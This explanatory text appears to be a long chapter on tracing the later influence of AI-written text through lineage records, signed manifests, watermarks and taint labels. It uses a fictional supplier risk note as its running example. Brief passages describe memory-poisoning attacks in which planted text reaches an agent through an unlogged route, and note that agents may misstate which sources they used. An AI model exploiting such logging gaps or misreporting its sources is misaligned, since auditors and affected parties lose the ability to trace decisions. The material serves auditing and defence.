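# Tracing the Indirect Influence of AI Outputs: Provenance Records, Information-Flow Control and Watermarks

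## What it means to trace the indirect influence of an AI output

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text that people and programs often store in reports, databases, computer code and web pages. Other software reads it there, sometimes months later and in another company, and the text can then affect a decision or the behaviour of a newer model. Tracing indirect influence means following such text from when a model wrote it to the later events it helped cause, or working back from a later event.

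The methods come from several fields. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a general model for recording the origins of data. Computer-security researchers have worked since the 1970s on controlling where information may flow inside a system. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on both traditions to survey how to trace the behaviour of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps such as searching a database or sending a message. Research on training data, the text from which a model learns, has its own surveys and partly its own vocabulary.

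### One note, two paths

In a fictional example, a manufacturer asks a language model to assess a supplier of metal castings. The model writes in a short risk note that the supplier has lost its largest customer, may run short of cash by spring, and is high risk. An agent saves the note in the manufacturer's supplier database. Four months later, the agent compares bids for a contract, retrieves the note and rejects the supplier. Meanwhile, the manufacturer has put the note on a public web page. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, collects the page, and an AI developer includes the copy in the training data for the original model's successor. The note can reach both the automated decision and the new model even if it is true and nobody was careless.

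Both paths exist in practice because text is easier to reuse than to check. Agents carry notes from one session to the next. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, text that entered memory in the first session was still reaching the agent just before the twentieth. Training sets are too large for anyone to read; *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) cites one web collection of up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In a documented case of the decision path, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) found that officials had used rationales written by ChatGPT in choosing which humanities grants to cancel in April 2025, though people, not software, made the final choice. For the training path, Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that about 150,000 published transcripts from one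 of its own AI experiments had entered the model's training data, and that an early version of the model sometimes repeated fictional details from the experiment.

The *source* of such a path is the point where the data of interest enters the system, here the model's output of the note. A *sink* is a point where someone checks for an effect, such as the contract decision or the successor's training run. *Provenance* is information about where a piece of data came from and who or what made it. The note's provenance would include the model's name and version, the date and the employee who asked. *Lineage* is the record of the steps by which data was copied, transformed and used. The note's lineage would show that it was saved to the database, posted on the page, collected by the crawler and added to the training set. Hohensinner and colleagues make the same distinction between origin and later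 transformation, and remark that people often treat the two words as synonyms. The distinction matters in practice because a note can have a perfect label of origin even if nobody has any record of where its copies went.

Influence also takes two forms, and a method that detects one can miss the other. Suppose the refusal letter says that the supplier "may run short of cash by spring", words that came from the note. This is an *explicit flow*, in which content from the source passes into the result, copied or transformed. Now suppose that company policy allows only one standard refusal letter. The agent reads "high risk", decides to refuse and sends the standard text. Comparing the letter with the note reveals no shared content, although the note may have caused the refusal. This is an *implicit flow*, in which the source changes the agent's action but none of its content appears in the result.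 In an ordinary computer program, the note would be in the condition of an if-statement rather than in the printed value. Implicit flows matter here because a yes-or-no decision has almost no room for copied content.

### Present, used, changed the result

An auditor who writes that the note "influenced" the decision may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | The refused contract | The successor model |
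|---|---|---|
| The output was present | The note was in the supplier database when the agent ran | The training set contained a copy of the note |
| The output was used | The agent retrieved the note and the model received it as input | The training run processed the copy |
| The output changed the result | Without the note, the agent would have accepted the bid | Without the copy, the successor would behave differently |

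An AI output can be present in a database or a training collection without being used. The database may hold thousands of notes that the agent never opens, and a developer may filter a page out of the collection before training starts. Even when the agent reads a note, the note may not change the result, since the agent may have refused because of the price.

Wang and colleagues make this distinction in their account of an agent's run. Their Use relation records that a step took an item as input, and Derive records that one item's content is a transformation of another's. Depend-on is the strong relation and means that the item shaped what the step did. Software can record Use as it happens, but Depend-on must always be inferred. An agent will normally use more stored items, such as the note, than its decision depends on, so a use record is a reasonable starting point but doesn't show which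 items influenced the decision.

The claim that an output changed a result is a claim of *counterfactual influence*: the result would have differed without the output. For the contract, the obvious test is to run the decision again with the same bids and the same instructions but with the note deleted. A single rerun proves little, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to identical inputs. The better comparison is between two frequencies:

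effect of the note = P(refusal with the note) − P(refusal without it)

If the agent refuses in 90 of 100 reruns with the note and in 20 of 100 without it (invented figures), the note raised the chance of refusal by about 70 percentage points. This does not prove that the note caused the particular refusal the supplier received, because the agent sometimes refuses without seeing the note.

The result of the test also depends on what "without the note" means. An auditor could delete the note or replace it with a neutral one, and the results may differ if the agent treats a missing assessment as a warning sign. Redundant documents can also hide influence. Suppose the database also holds a credit report with the same warning. The agent refuses the supplier if either document remains, so removing only one doesn't change the decision, but the supplier wins the contract if both are removed. An auditor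 who suspects this has to test documents in groups, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of documents.

The grants case has this difficulty. Justin Fox, an official of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a federal cost-cutting body, gave ChatGPT short grant descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He put the answers into the spreadsheets from which he and a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, picked grants to cancel. That establishes presence and use. But the US District Court for the Southern District of New York also lists other grounds for selecting grants, including keyword searches and the fact that the previous administration had made the award. About 1,477 grants went onto the cancellation lists, and only about 40 of the previous administration's grants survived. The acting head of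 the agency, Michael McDonald, asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationale showed no DEI component, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. For those grants, the content of the rationale seems to have made little difference. It more plausibly mattered for grants that the agency's own staff had marked "not applicable", because Fox used ChatGPT specifically to find reasons to cancel them.

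Officials can be responsible for using an AI output whether or not it changed the outcome for any particular grant. The government called ChatGPT an "intermediary step". SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected* reports that the judge rejected this description because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

On the training path, the counterfactual test takes far more compute because it requires a second training run without the text in question. Anthropic therefore presents its explanation of its model's odd behaviour as a belief. The evidence is good but circumstantial. The model mentioned "Jones Foods", an invented company from the experiment with a name so peculiar that it has few other likely sources. It did so mostly when the prompt used the experiment's unusual format or touched on animal welfare, the experiment's subject.

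Common words leave much weaker clues. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. The company found many examples containing these words in the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 (adjust it after its main training), and it describes a loop in which a model's outputs become training data and strengthen the habit. Yet it traced the root of the habit to a reward signal for a playful "Nerdy" personality, which gave higher scores to answers with creature words. Because OpenAI then both removed that signal and filtered the training data, a later drop in these words would not show how much the recycled outputs had contributed.

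### Forward and backward

If the manufacturer learns that its note was wrong, it will want to know what the note affected, which is the *forward* question. The supplier that received the refusal letter will want to know what affected the decision, which is the *backward* question. A provenance graph is a directed graph that links data items to the steps that produced and used them. If the graph is complete, one can answer the forward question by following the arrows out of the note, and the backward question by tracing them back from the refusal.

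Gaps in real records make the forward and backward questions hard for different reasons. Someone asking the forward question does not know where to look. The manufacturer, for example, can search its own database but not a stranger's training set. For the backward question, the starting point is known, but there are too many possible sources to check. They include everything the agent read or, for a trained model, the whole training set.

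The grant holders had to work backward, and they made little progress until they went to court. One version of the termination letter in evidence cites changed priorities and the President's agenda but does not mention ChatGPT. McDonald, whose name was on the letter, testified that he did not know anyone had used ChatGPT. When the court first ruled, in 2025, it had none of the details about ChatGPT. The government later produced 27 documents as the record of its decision, which the court held was incomplete because the law requires everything "directly or indirectly considered" by the people who decided.

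Anthropic also worked backward, from strange answers to a dataset. As a remedy, it now adds canary strings to the transcripts it publishes, which helps with tracing forward. These fixed, machine-readable sequences let a developer find the transcripts and leave them out of a training set.

### Where the evidence comes from

Some evidence arises while the system runs. If the supplier database logs each time the agent opens a note, the auditor has a record of use that does not rely on anyone's memory. But according to Wang and colleagues, a log can record that an agent produced a message, not that the outcome would have differed without it. If an agent opens the note at 10:02 and refuses the bid at 10:03, the order alone does not show that the note affected the refusal, so the survey does not count mere succession as a relation.

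A system's design can also supply evidence. The manufacturer could build its agent so that the component that picks the winning bid receives only prices and audited accounts. If the design is sound and the running software matches it, an investigator can know without searching a log that the note's wording did not reach that component. Such guarantees are mainly useful for ruling out influence, and they cover only the paths the designers thought of. If another component reads the notes and decides which bids go forward, the note can still affect which bid wins.

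Everything else is inference after the fact, from reruns with an item removed, comparisons of texts or statistical tests on a trained model. Such inference is usually the only way to support the claim that an output changed a result, but its quality varies widely. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that methods that search for documents to support a finished answer may find a source that justifies the answer but did not produce it. Wang and colleagues class an agent's own explanation as the weakest evidence, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions. An auditor can still use the explanation to decide what to test.

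### Two ways for a trace to be wrong

A trace produces a *false positive* when it links the note to a decision that the note did not influence, and a *false negative* when it misses a link that exists. Which links count as errors depends on whether the trace claims to show use or causation. If the agent loads fifty notes and only one sways it, a log that lists all fifty is correct as a record of use but contains forty-nine false positives as a list of causes.

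False negatives often come from a route that nobody thought to record. For example, an employee might retype the note into an email, or a second model might summarise it in different words. In one example from *MemoryDojo*, a memory system answered a query with 12 stored facts, none of which contained the planted text. The system then followed links from those facts to 7 earlier episodes, one of which contained the planted text, and passed it to the agent. If only the first search results had been logged, the agent's decision would have appeared unaffected by the planted text.

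When real influence is rare, even a test with a low error rate can produce mostly false positives. Suppose that the note, through all its copies, affected 20 out of 10,000 decisions, and that a test catches 90 per cent of the affected ones while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 18 decisions correctly and about 100 wrongly, so roughly 85 per cent of the flagged decisions are mistakes. That is acceptable for a company that only wants a list of decisions to recheck, but a supplier who wants to prove that it lost the contract because of the note needs either a much lower false-positive rate or a second, independent piece of evidence about its own case.

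## Lineage records: writing down where data came from and where it went

The most direct way to follow the risk note is to have every program that handles it log its inputs and outputs. An auditor can then join these entries into a provenance graph and search it. The value of the search depends on exactly what each entry records and on whether the note stays inside the systems that write the entries.

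### A PROV graph for the risk note

PROV, the World Wide Web Consortium's general model for such records, has three basic types. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines an *entity* as a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An *activity* occurs over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent. This is wider than "AI agent", since it also covers people and companies.

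Because an entity has "fixed aspects", a risk note that an employee corrects in March becomes a new entity, which PROV can link to the old one as a revision. If both versions were recorded as one entity, an auditor could not tell which wording the agent read in April.

Relations connect the three types, and their names are verbs in the past tense because a PROV record describes only what has already happened. The manufacturer's record of the note could contain these statements:

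| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| assessment *used* accounts | The model received the supplier's accounts |
| note *wasGeneratedBy* assessment | The model call produced the note |
| comparison *used* note | The purchasing agent read the note while comparing bids |
| comparison *used* bids | It also read the bids |
| comparison *wasAssociatedWith* purchasing agent | The purchasing agent had a role in the comparison |
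| purchasing agent *actedOnBehalfOf* manufacturer | The manufacturer keeps some responsibility for the outcome |
| refusal *wasGeneratedBy* comparison | The comparison produced the refusal |
| publication *used* note | The web software read the note |
| web page *wasGeneratedBy* publication | The web software produced the page |
| web page *wasDerivedFrom* note | The page is a transformed copy of the note |

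Each statement is an arrow from its first item to its last. The arrows for use, generation and derivation point from later things to earlier ones, so a forward query has to follow them in reverse.

Suppose the manufacturer learns that the supplier never lost its largest customer. It searches the records for every activity that used the note and finds the comparison and the publication. It then looks for what those activities generated and finds the refusal and the web page. The search stops there because no recorded activity used the web page, even though a crawler has copied it.

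The supplier's backward query starts at the refusal. The comparison generated the refusal and used the note and the bids. The assessment generated the note and used the accounts. The query therefore returns the note, the bids and the accounts, along with the two activities that connect them to the refusal.

Both queries find a path between the note and the refusal, yet the table has no *wasDerivedFrom* statement for that pair. Moreau and Missier explain that a chain of usage and generation is necessary but not sufficient for one entity to derive from another. In their example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. PROV doesn't specify how to establish a derivation. The manufacturer can justify a derivation between the note and the web page by comparing the two texts, but for the refusal it would need other evidence,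 such as reruns without the note.

A record with reliable times can at least rule out some influence. In PROV, usage is the moment when an activity begins to use an entity, and the entity cannot have affected the activity before then. If the agent completed the refusal at 10:03 and first opened the note at 10:05, that reading of the note did not cause the refusal.

### Jobs, runs and datasets

PROV supplies a vocabulary, but a program has to produce the entries. OpenLineage is an open-source standard that data-processing tools use to report their work as they run. Its *Object Model* defines a *job* as a process that consumes or produces data, a *run* as one occurrence of that job, and a *dataset* as a discrete collection of data, typically a database table, a stored file or a directory. In PROV terms, a run is an activity and a dataset is an entity.

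Suppose a job copies the manufacturer's supplier notes to its website every night. When the job starts on 3 March, it sends a START event with a unique run identifier and the notes table listed as an input. When it finishes, it sends a COMPLETE event with the same identifier and a web directory listed as an output. OpenLineage's *The Run Cycle* specifies that the events of one run are cumulative, so the receiving software has to combine them to get a complete record of the run. It can then connect runs that share a dataset. If a second job reads the web directory, the path from the notes table continues through that job.

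This scheme works less well for an AI agent that handles requests all day. OpenLineage treats continuously running programs as services, which may never send a COMPLETE event and may report at intervals or for each request. If the purchasing agent reports once an hour, a single report may list everything the agent read for a dozen contracts, and an auditor cannot tell which data it read for each decision.

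OpenLineage's default rule also creates false links, because it connects every input of a run to every output. In *Toward More Precise Lineage*, Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues describe a job that reads tables A and B and writes tables C and D. A feeds only C and B feeds only D, but software reading the event may infer four links, two of them false. Similarly, if the manufacturer's nightly job also turned delivery times into a warehouse report, the record would suggest that the report depended on the risk notes.

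Obuchowski and colleagues propose an experimental extension that lets a tool state each link explicitly. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* gives the example of a job that reads customers and orders and writes a summary of each. Its event contains only the two real links, from each input to its own summary. The extension can also record data that one job passes directly to another in memory, which the older format could not express. That would suit agents that pass text to each other without saving it.

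Explicit links help only if the tool's builders know which input feeds which output. They know this for a job that copies tables, but when a job sends fifty notes to a language model and receives one decision, they can say only that all fifty went in.

### What counts as an origin: a three-row example

Database researchers have worked out exact rules for determining how an output depends on each input. They found that the question "where did this come from?" has several correct answers. A small table can illustrate them, with each row named by a letter.

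| Row | Supplier | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 17 | warning | the AI-written risk note |
| *c* | 17 | warning | a credit report |
| *b* | 17 | bid | €410,000 |

Someone asks the database for the price of every bid whose supplier has at least one warning. The database pairs the bid with each warning that has the same supplier number, removes duplicates and returns a single price, €410,000.

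*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of origin for such an answer. *Where-provenance* is the location the database extracted the value from, here the content field of row *b*. *Why-provenance* is the source data that influenced the answer's existence. Here it consists of two sets of rows, {*b*, *n*} and {*b*, *c*}, either of which is enough to produce the price.

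The risk note is in the why-provenance but not in the where-provenance, because it helps determine whether the price appears without contributing any characters to it. This is the database version of an implicit flow. A lineage tool that records only where values were copied from would miss the note, even if it recorded every copy correctly.

*How-provenance* also records how the rows combined. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, treat provenance as an annotation on each row and calculate with the annotations. Multiplication stands for rows used together and addition for alternatives, so the annotation of the answer is

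*b·n + b·c*

Setting *n* to 0 shows what would happen without the note. The term *b·c* remains, so the price still appears. If *c* is also 0, nothing remains and the price disappears. The algebra therefore handles redundant documents without any reruns.

Replacing every letter in the same expression with 1 gives 2, the number of ways to derive the answer and the number of copies the database would return if it kept duplicates. Green and colleagues show that why-provenance and the counting of duplicates are special cases of one calculation over a *semiring*, a structure with addition and multiplication but not necessarily subtraction. Exponents and coefficients carry information too. In *Principles of scalable data management*, Gatterbauer interprets 2*r*² + *rs* to mean that the output has three derivations, two that use row *r* twice and one that uses *r* and *s* once each.

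### Why a model call has no such formula

The algebra works because each database operation has a defined meaning. A join produces a row if and only if two particular rows match, so the formula follows from the query. A language model has no step at which it joins the note to the bid and leaves out the delivery schedule. It computes each new word from all the text before it, using billions of learned numbers and usually a random choice at the end.

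One could still write a formula for the refusal, but it would be the product of everything involved: the note, the bids, the instructions, the model's parameters and the random choice. Setting *n* to 0 would then wrongly predict that removing the note always removes the refusal. Finding out whether it does requires running the model again. Security researchers deliberately accept this crude approximation when they label everything a model produces as dependent on everything it read.

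Training has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that a model stores what it has learned as numerical parameters, which do not link back to the training data by default. A record can therefore list the documents used in a training run without connecting any of them to a particular ability or behavior of the finished model. Text that a model reads while answering a request does not change its parameters. Once the purchasing agent has finished, inspecting the model cannot reveal that it read the note, so the record has to exist outside the model.

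A lineage record has to exist from the start. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) contrasts eager systems, which carry annotations along while a query runs, with lazy ones, which work out provenance later, when someone asks. The lazy approach is attractive for databases because the query and the old data are enough to reconstruct an answer's origins. The equivalent for a model call would be to ask the model afterwards what it relied on, and its answer would be weak evidence.

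### How finely to record

A lineage record can have one entry per dataset, per document, or per row or passage. OpenLineage usually has one entry per dataset, so the manufacturer would know only that its agent read the notes table, which may hold thousands of notes. An entry for each document would identify the risk note, and an entry for each passage would separate the claim about the lost customer from the claim about cash.

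Records for smaller units of text take more space. FineWeb, a web collection of up to 15 trillion tokens cited by Hohensinner and colleagues, takes up 44 terabytes. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per document and 100 bytes per entry, document-level records would add 1.5 terabytes, or about 3 per cent. Entries for sentence-length passages of 20 tokens would take 75 terabytes, more than the text itself. On these assumptions, it is practical to keep a record for each document in a training set, but not for each sentence.

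Published measurements are few and don't compare these levels directly. Gatterbauer's course slides, drawing on a talk by Tannen, give an overhead of about 30 per cent for provenance in ORCHESTRA, a research system for sharing data between databases. ORCHESTRA's records are fine-grained, but they cover exact database operations, not model calls.

*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) describes yProv4ML, a software library that writes PROV records of a training run's settings, files and measurements. One record took up 39.82 megabytes as ordinary text. Storing the series of measurements in more compact file formats reduced the total to 2.74 megabytes in one format and 2.35 in another. Much of that reduction was possible because the original text was inefficient, since compressing it alone brought it down to 8.65 megabytes. These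 sizes are tiny next to a large model, but the records describe the run as a whole and have no entry for each training document. The paper does not report how much the recording slowed training.

Padovani and colleagues attribute the limited use of provenance in machine learning partly to the work of adding it to existing code and to benefits that developers do not see immediately, so storage may not be the main obstacle. For agents, the work would extend well beyond one program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes "decision–action lineage", a chain of entries covering the source data, retrieval, the model's inference, the decision, the action and its effects, with a separate entry whenever one agent hands work to another. In the supplier's case, this would connect the retrieved note to the refusal letter and the lost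 contract. The term is the book's own and is not yet an established standard.

### Signed records that travel with a file

The records described so far stay in the systems of whoever made them, so a reader who finds a published item elsewhere cannot consult them. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, addresses this with a standard for putting the record inside the file.

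Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, explain how this works for images. The record, called a *manifest*, contains statements, known as assertions, about who made the image, how and when, and from which earlier images. Those earlier images may have their own manifests, so the manifests together form a graph. One assertion, a cryptographic hash of the pixels, is compulsory. The hash is a short value that changes if even one pixel changes. The software gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key.

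Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and recompute the hash. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the image and its claim have not changed since they were signed. The check shows that the holder of the key made the assertions, but not that they were true.

A manifest is easy to lose. Collomosse and Parsons reported in 2024 that all social media sites routinely stripped this metadata from images. The cryptographic hash can't be used to find the manifest again, because sites also resize and compress images, which changes the pixels and therefore the hash.

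A *fingerprint* tolerates such changes. A neural network computes this code from the visible content. The network is trained to give similar codes to an image and its resized copies, and a different code to an edited version. Someone with a stripped image can compute its fingerprint and search a repository of manifests for the closest matches. A second neural network then compares the image with each candidate to remove false matches. But an image without metadata may never have had any, so a browser relying on fingerprints would have to query the repository for every unlabelled image on a page.

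An image watermark solves that problem by showing that a manifest exists. It is a nearly invisible pattern in the pixels that encodes an identifier, which the browser uses to request the manifest. In a 100-bit example for TrustMark, Collomosse and Parsons' own watermark, 28 bits go to correcting errors and 72 remain for the identifier. Those 72 bits are far too few to hold the manifest itself, but they allow 2⁷² different identifiers.

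Anyone can remove a watermark of this open kind or copy it onto another picture. To catch copying, the browser compares the fingerprint stored in the manifest with that of the image on the screen. The two will differ if the watermark was copied onto an unrelated picture. No such check can restore a removed watermark, but a fingerprint search may still find the manifest.

If the manufacturer had published an AI-generated picture with its risk note, a later reader might find the picture's origin this way. The note is harder to trace because a person can reproduce its words without the original file. If an employee retypes it into an email, the email won't carry the signed manifest.

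### Records of training data, and proofs about them

Tracing the training path depends on how well dataset creators and AI developers document their collections, and that documentation has long been poor. The Data Provenance Initiative audited widely used training datasets. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the audit found problems with licensing and attribution, including ambiguous or missing metadata. Missing attribution also makes AI outputs harder to trace. If a dataset's page describes its contents only as "web text", nobody can tell from the page whether a model or a person wrote them.

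More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Hohensinner and colleagues report that the main developers keep the data behind their flagship models secret, and that a model trained on another model's output inherits the uncertainty about the first model's sources, adding to any uncertainty about its own. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide to making artificial data that protects the people behind the originals, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) call lineage tracking critical but "previously under-discussed". They warn that neglecting it could weaken the privacy guarantees. This gap is striking because a developer who generates training data on purpose controls both how the data is produced and where it is used, and so is in the best position to record both.

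Anyone reading a list of training data, even a detailed one, has to trust the developer that it is accurate. Akgül and colleagues propose a cryptographic scheme that reduces how much trust is needed. The developer computes a hash of each item in the dataset, then hashes those hashes in groups, and repeats this until a single value remains. This value is called a *commitment* because the developer cannot later change an item without changing the value. The scheme also commits the developer to information about sources, licences, preprocessing and limits on how much of each type of data the training may use.

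For each training step, the developer then produces a cryptographic proof that the step drew its examples from the committed dataset by the declared method and updated the model by the declared rules. The system combines these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. The proofs are *zero-knowledge*, so a checker can verify the claim without seeing the data.

Akgül and colleagues report in a preprint that, by their own measurements, the final certificate is 4 to 6 megabytes and can be checked in under 200 milliseconds. Producing it takes much longer, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for each training step, so a run of 1,000 steps would need roughly five to nine hours of proving if one machine handled the steps one after another. The method also replaces some of the usual arithmetic with approximations, which made the model slightly worse at predicting text (its perplexity rose by 2 to 3 per cent).

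Such a certificate could show that a developer fine-tuned a model on a committed dataset containing the risk note. It would not cover earlier training, because the proof begins with a publicly available model. If that model had already learned from the note, the certificate would look the same. The measurements also cover only fine-tuning that changes a small set of added parameters, so they do not show that such a proof would be practical for the full training of a large model.

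The mathematics also cannot show whether a description is true. If someone wrongly labels the note "written by a person" before the developer makes the commitment, the proof preserves the mistake.

### Where the record breaks

The chain of records probably breaks most often when somebody copies the text outside the recorded system. OpenLineage derives a dataset's name from its physical location, so when the crawler stores the manufacturer's web page on the AI developer's servers, the copy has a new name. The two records connect only if the crawler reports the original page's address. An employee who pastes the note into a private spreadsheet creates the same gap within one company. After such a break, an investigator can only compare texts or look for a watermark in the wording.

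Records can also be wrong or incomplete in ways that no format check will catch. OpenLineage's specification requires an event to include the time, the run and the job, but the lists of inputs and outputs are optional. If the purchasing agent reads the note but doesn't list it as an input, the event is still valid. In yProv4ML, an item counts as an output unless the user marks it as an input. If a developer forgot to mark a training file, the record would list the file as an output of the run, and a forward query from the file would not reach the model.

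Signatures help against later tampering but not against such errors. A second record from a different program is a better safeguard. For example, if the database keeps its own log of who opened which note, an auditor can compare it with the agent's events and look for readings the agent did not report. PROV supports such checks by letting an organisation record the provenance of the provenance record, including who made it.

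Even a complete and accurate record proves only that the agent used the note, not that the note affected the decision. The manufacturer can test for an effect later, provided the record preserves the note as the agent saw it, the other documents, the instructions, and the model's version and settings. If the manufacturer has kept only hashes, it can confirm that a surviving copy of the note is the one the agent read, but it cannot rebuild the missing inputs and run the decision again.

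## Taint labels: computing which results depend on a source

An auditor with a lineage record still has to search it to learn whether the risk note contributed to a particular decision. Taint tracking determines this while the system runs. The system attaches a *taint label* to the note and to every value computed from it. The label marks a value as dependent, or possibly dependent, on a given source. If the refusal carries the label, the note may have affected it. If it doesn't, and the labelling rules are sound, the note did not affect it. *Information-flow control* adds restrictions on what labelled data may affect, such as a rule that AI-written text may not decide a contract without a person's approval.

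### The lattice and the join rule

The standard rules for combining labels come from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Denning wanted to stop programs from passing secrets to unauthorised users, even through intermediate steps, but the rules work equally well for tracing.

The labels have an order, which determines where data may go. In the simplest case, the labels are public and secret, and public data may flow into a secret file but not the other way round. Denning also describes a richer case in which each label is a set. In the purchasing system, a value's label can be the set of sources it depends on, for example {note}, {bid}, {note, bid} or the empty set {}. Data may then flow only into a place whose label includes all of the data's sources.

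When an operation combines several values, the result takes the *join* of their labels, which is the lowest label that all of them may flow into. For sets of sources, the join is simply the union. With ⊔ as the sign for a join, the rule is

label(result) = label(x₁) ⊔ label(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

A *lattice* is an order in which every pair of labels has a join and a highest label that may flow into both. Denning shows that giving the result of combining two values a lower label than the join of their labels would be inconsistent. Suppose a system permits *c := a + b* but forbids *c := a*. A program could set *b* to 0 and use the permitted statement to copy *a* into *c*.

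The rule applies regardless of what the operation does with its inputs. If a program multiplies a risk score by zero, the result still gets the score's label, even though it is always zero. Such false alarms result from designing the rule not to miss a real dependence.

A five-line program shows the rule at work:

| Line | Statement | Label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | risk := text of the AI-written note | risk: {note} |
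| 2 | price := amount of the bid | price: {bid} |
| 3 | memo := price followed by risk | memo: {note, bid} |
| 4 | decision := "accept" | decision: {} |
| 5 | if risk contains "high risk" then decision := "refuse" | decision: {note} |

Line 3 is an explicit flow, and line 5 is an implicit one. The word "refuse" is a constant in the program and has an empty label, but whether the program assigns it depends on the note.

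To catch the implicit flow, the tracker needs a label for the program's current position, called the *program-counter label*. Denning credits this idea to J. S. Fenton. When the program enters the "if" in line 5, the tracker joins the condition's label, {note}, to the program-counter label. It then joins the program-counter label to the label of anything the program assigns inside the "if", so the decision gets {} ⊔ {note} = {note}. When the "if" ends, the program-counter label returns to its earlier value. *SPA* (2026), a security design for AI agents that keep data between requests, applies the same formula to every step of an agent's plan.

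The labels are more precise than the lineage record in one respect. A record of everything the program read would connect the bid to the decision, but the decision's label does not contain {bid} because no line uses the price to decide anything.

### Noninterference and its exceptions

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a precise definition of the absence of influence and named it *noninterference*. In the summary by SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence the outputs that the other part later sees. For the contract, let D(b, n) be the decision that the program reaches with bids *b* and note *n*. The note does not interfere with the decision if

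D(b, n₁) = D(b, n₂) for all bids b and all notes n₁ and n₂

If a language model makes the decision partly at random, both sides of the equation are probability distributions, and the note must leave every probability unchanged.

A test with reruns cannot support a claim this strong. If the agent refuses equally often with and without the risk note, the note had no measurable effect on those bids, but a differently worded note might have had one. Noninterference covers all possible notes, so proving it requires an argument about how the program works. Denning describes a compiler that provides such an argument by checking the labels in every statement, including both branches of each "if", before the program runs. Her model leaves out some indirect signals, such as a program's effect on the computer's load.

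A result can fail the check even if the source did not influence it. When an "if" statement tests the note but assigns "accept" in both branches, the decision gets the note's label even though no change to the note could change the decision.

Most useful systems need exceptions to noninterference. The manufacturer bought its assessment to use it, which a ban on all influence would prevent. *Endorsement* deliberately raises the trust given to data, as when an employee checks the risk note against audited accounts and marks it as trusted. *Declassification* deliberately removes a restriction on confidential data. For example, somebody has to permit the manufacturer to tell a bidder that it has lost, because this reveals something about rival bidders' secret prices.

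A language model can also make this judgement. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a privacy layer for personal agents. A program outside the agent intercepts every attempt to write or share data. Where necessary, it uses a separate model call, with no access to the agent's conversation, to compare the protected records with the proposed output. In the paper's tests, 0 to 3.3 per cent of the protected items still leaked. Although the program always intercepts the data, the decision to release it depends on a model that can be wrong.

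If the note's only label is "untrusted", an employee who endorses it removes that label, and with it the evidence that a model wrote the note. A system that needs to track both trust and origin should keep them as separate parts of the label and let endorsement change only the trust part.

### Tracking in running software, and the branch not taken

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2010) showed that run-time tracking was practical on ordinary phones. The system labelled private data on Android devices and followed it through apps until it left the phone. Android apps ran inside a virtual machine, software that executes an app's instructions, so TaintDroid could update the labels there. The team monitored 30 popular apps and found 20 that potentially misused private information. The 2014 version of *TaintDroid* reports a similar fraction for a second study in 2012.

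The slowdown was moderate. The 2010 *TaintDroid* abstract reports that a test program that kept the processor constantly busy ran 14 per cent slower. The 2014 version reports 32 per cent for such a test, but negligible overhead for interactive apps, which spend much of their time waiting for the user.

TaintDroid follows data from one variable to the next, but not the effect of a branch. In the five-line program, it would label the memo but not the decision. Run-time taint tracking generally has this limit. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) shows that the technique can enforce *explicit secrecy*, a guarantee that covers only explicit flows.

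Adding a program-counter label at run time catches more dependencies but still misses some. Denning shows this with a program by Fenton, with names changed here to fit the contract example. The variable *risky* is true if the note contains "high risk".

1. cleared := false; refuse := false
2. if not risky then cleared := true
3. if not cleared then refuse := true

| | If *risky* is true | If *risky* is false |
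|---|---|---|
| After line 2 | cleared = false, label {} | cleared = true, label {note} |
| After line 3 | refuse = true, label {} | refuse = false, label {} |

In both runs, *refuse* ends with the same value as *risky* and an empty label. The tracker changes a label only when the program executes an assignment. If the note is bad, the program skips the assignment in line 2, so *cleared* keeps its empty label, and the next test passes that label to *refuse*. If the note is good, the program skips the assignment in line 3, so *refuse* keeps its empty label.

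Denning's remedy is to have the compiler find every variable that a branch could change and insert an instruction that raises the variable's label whether or not the branch runs. This works because the compiler can read both branches.

### One note among twenty

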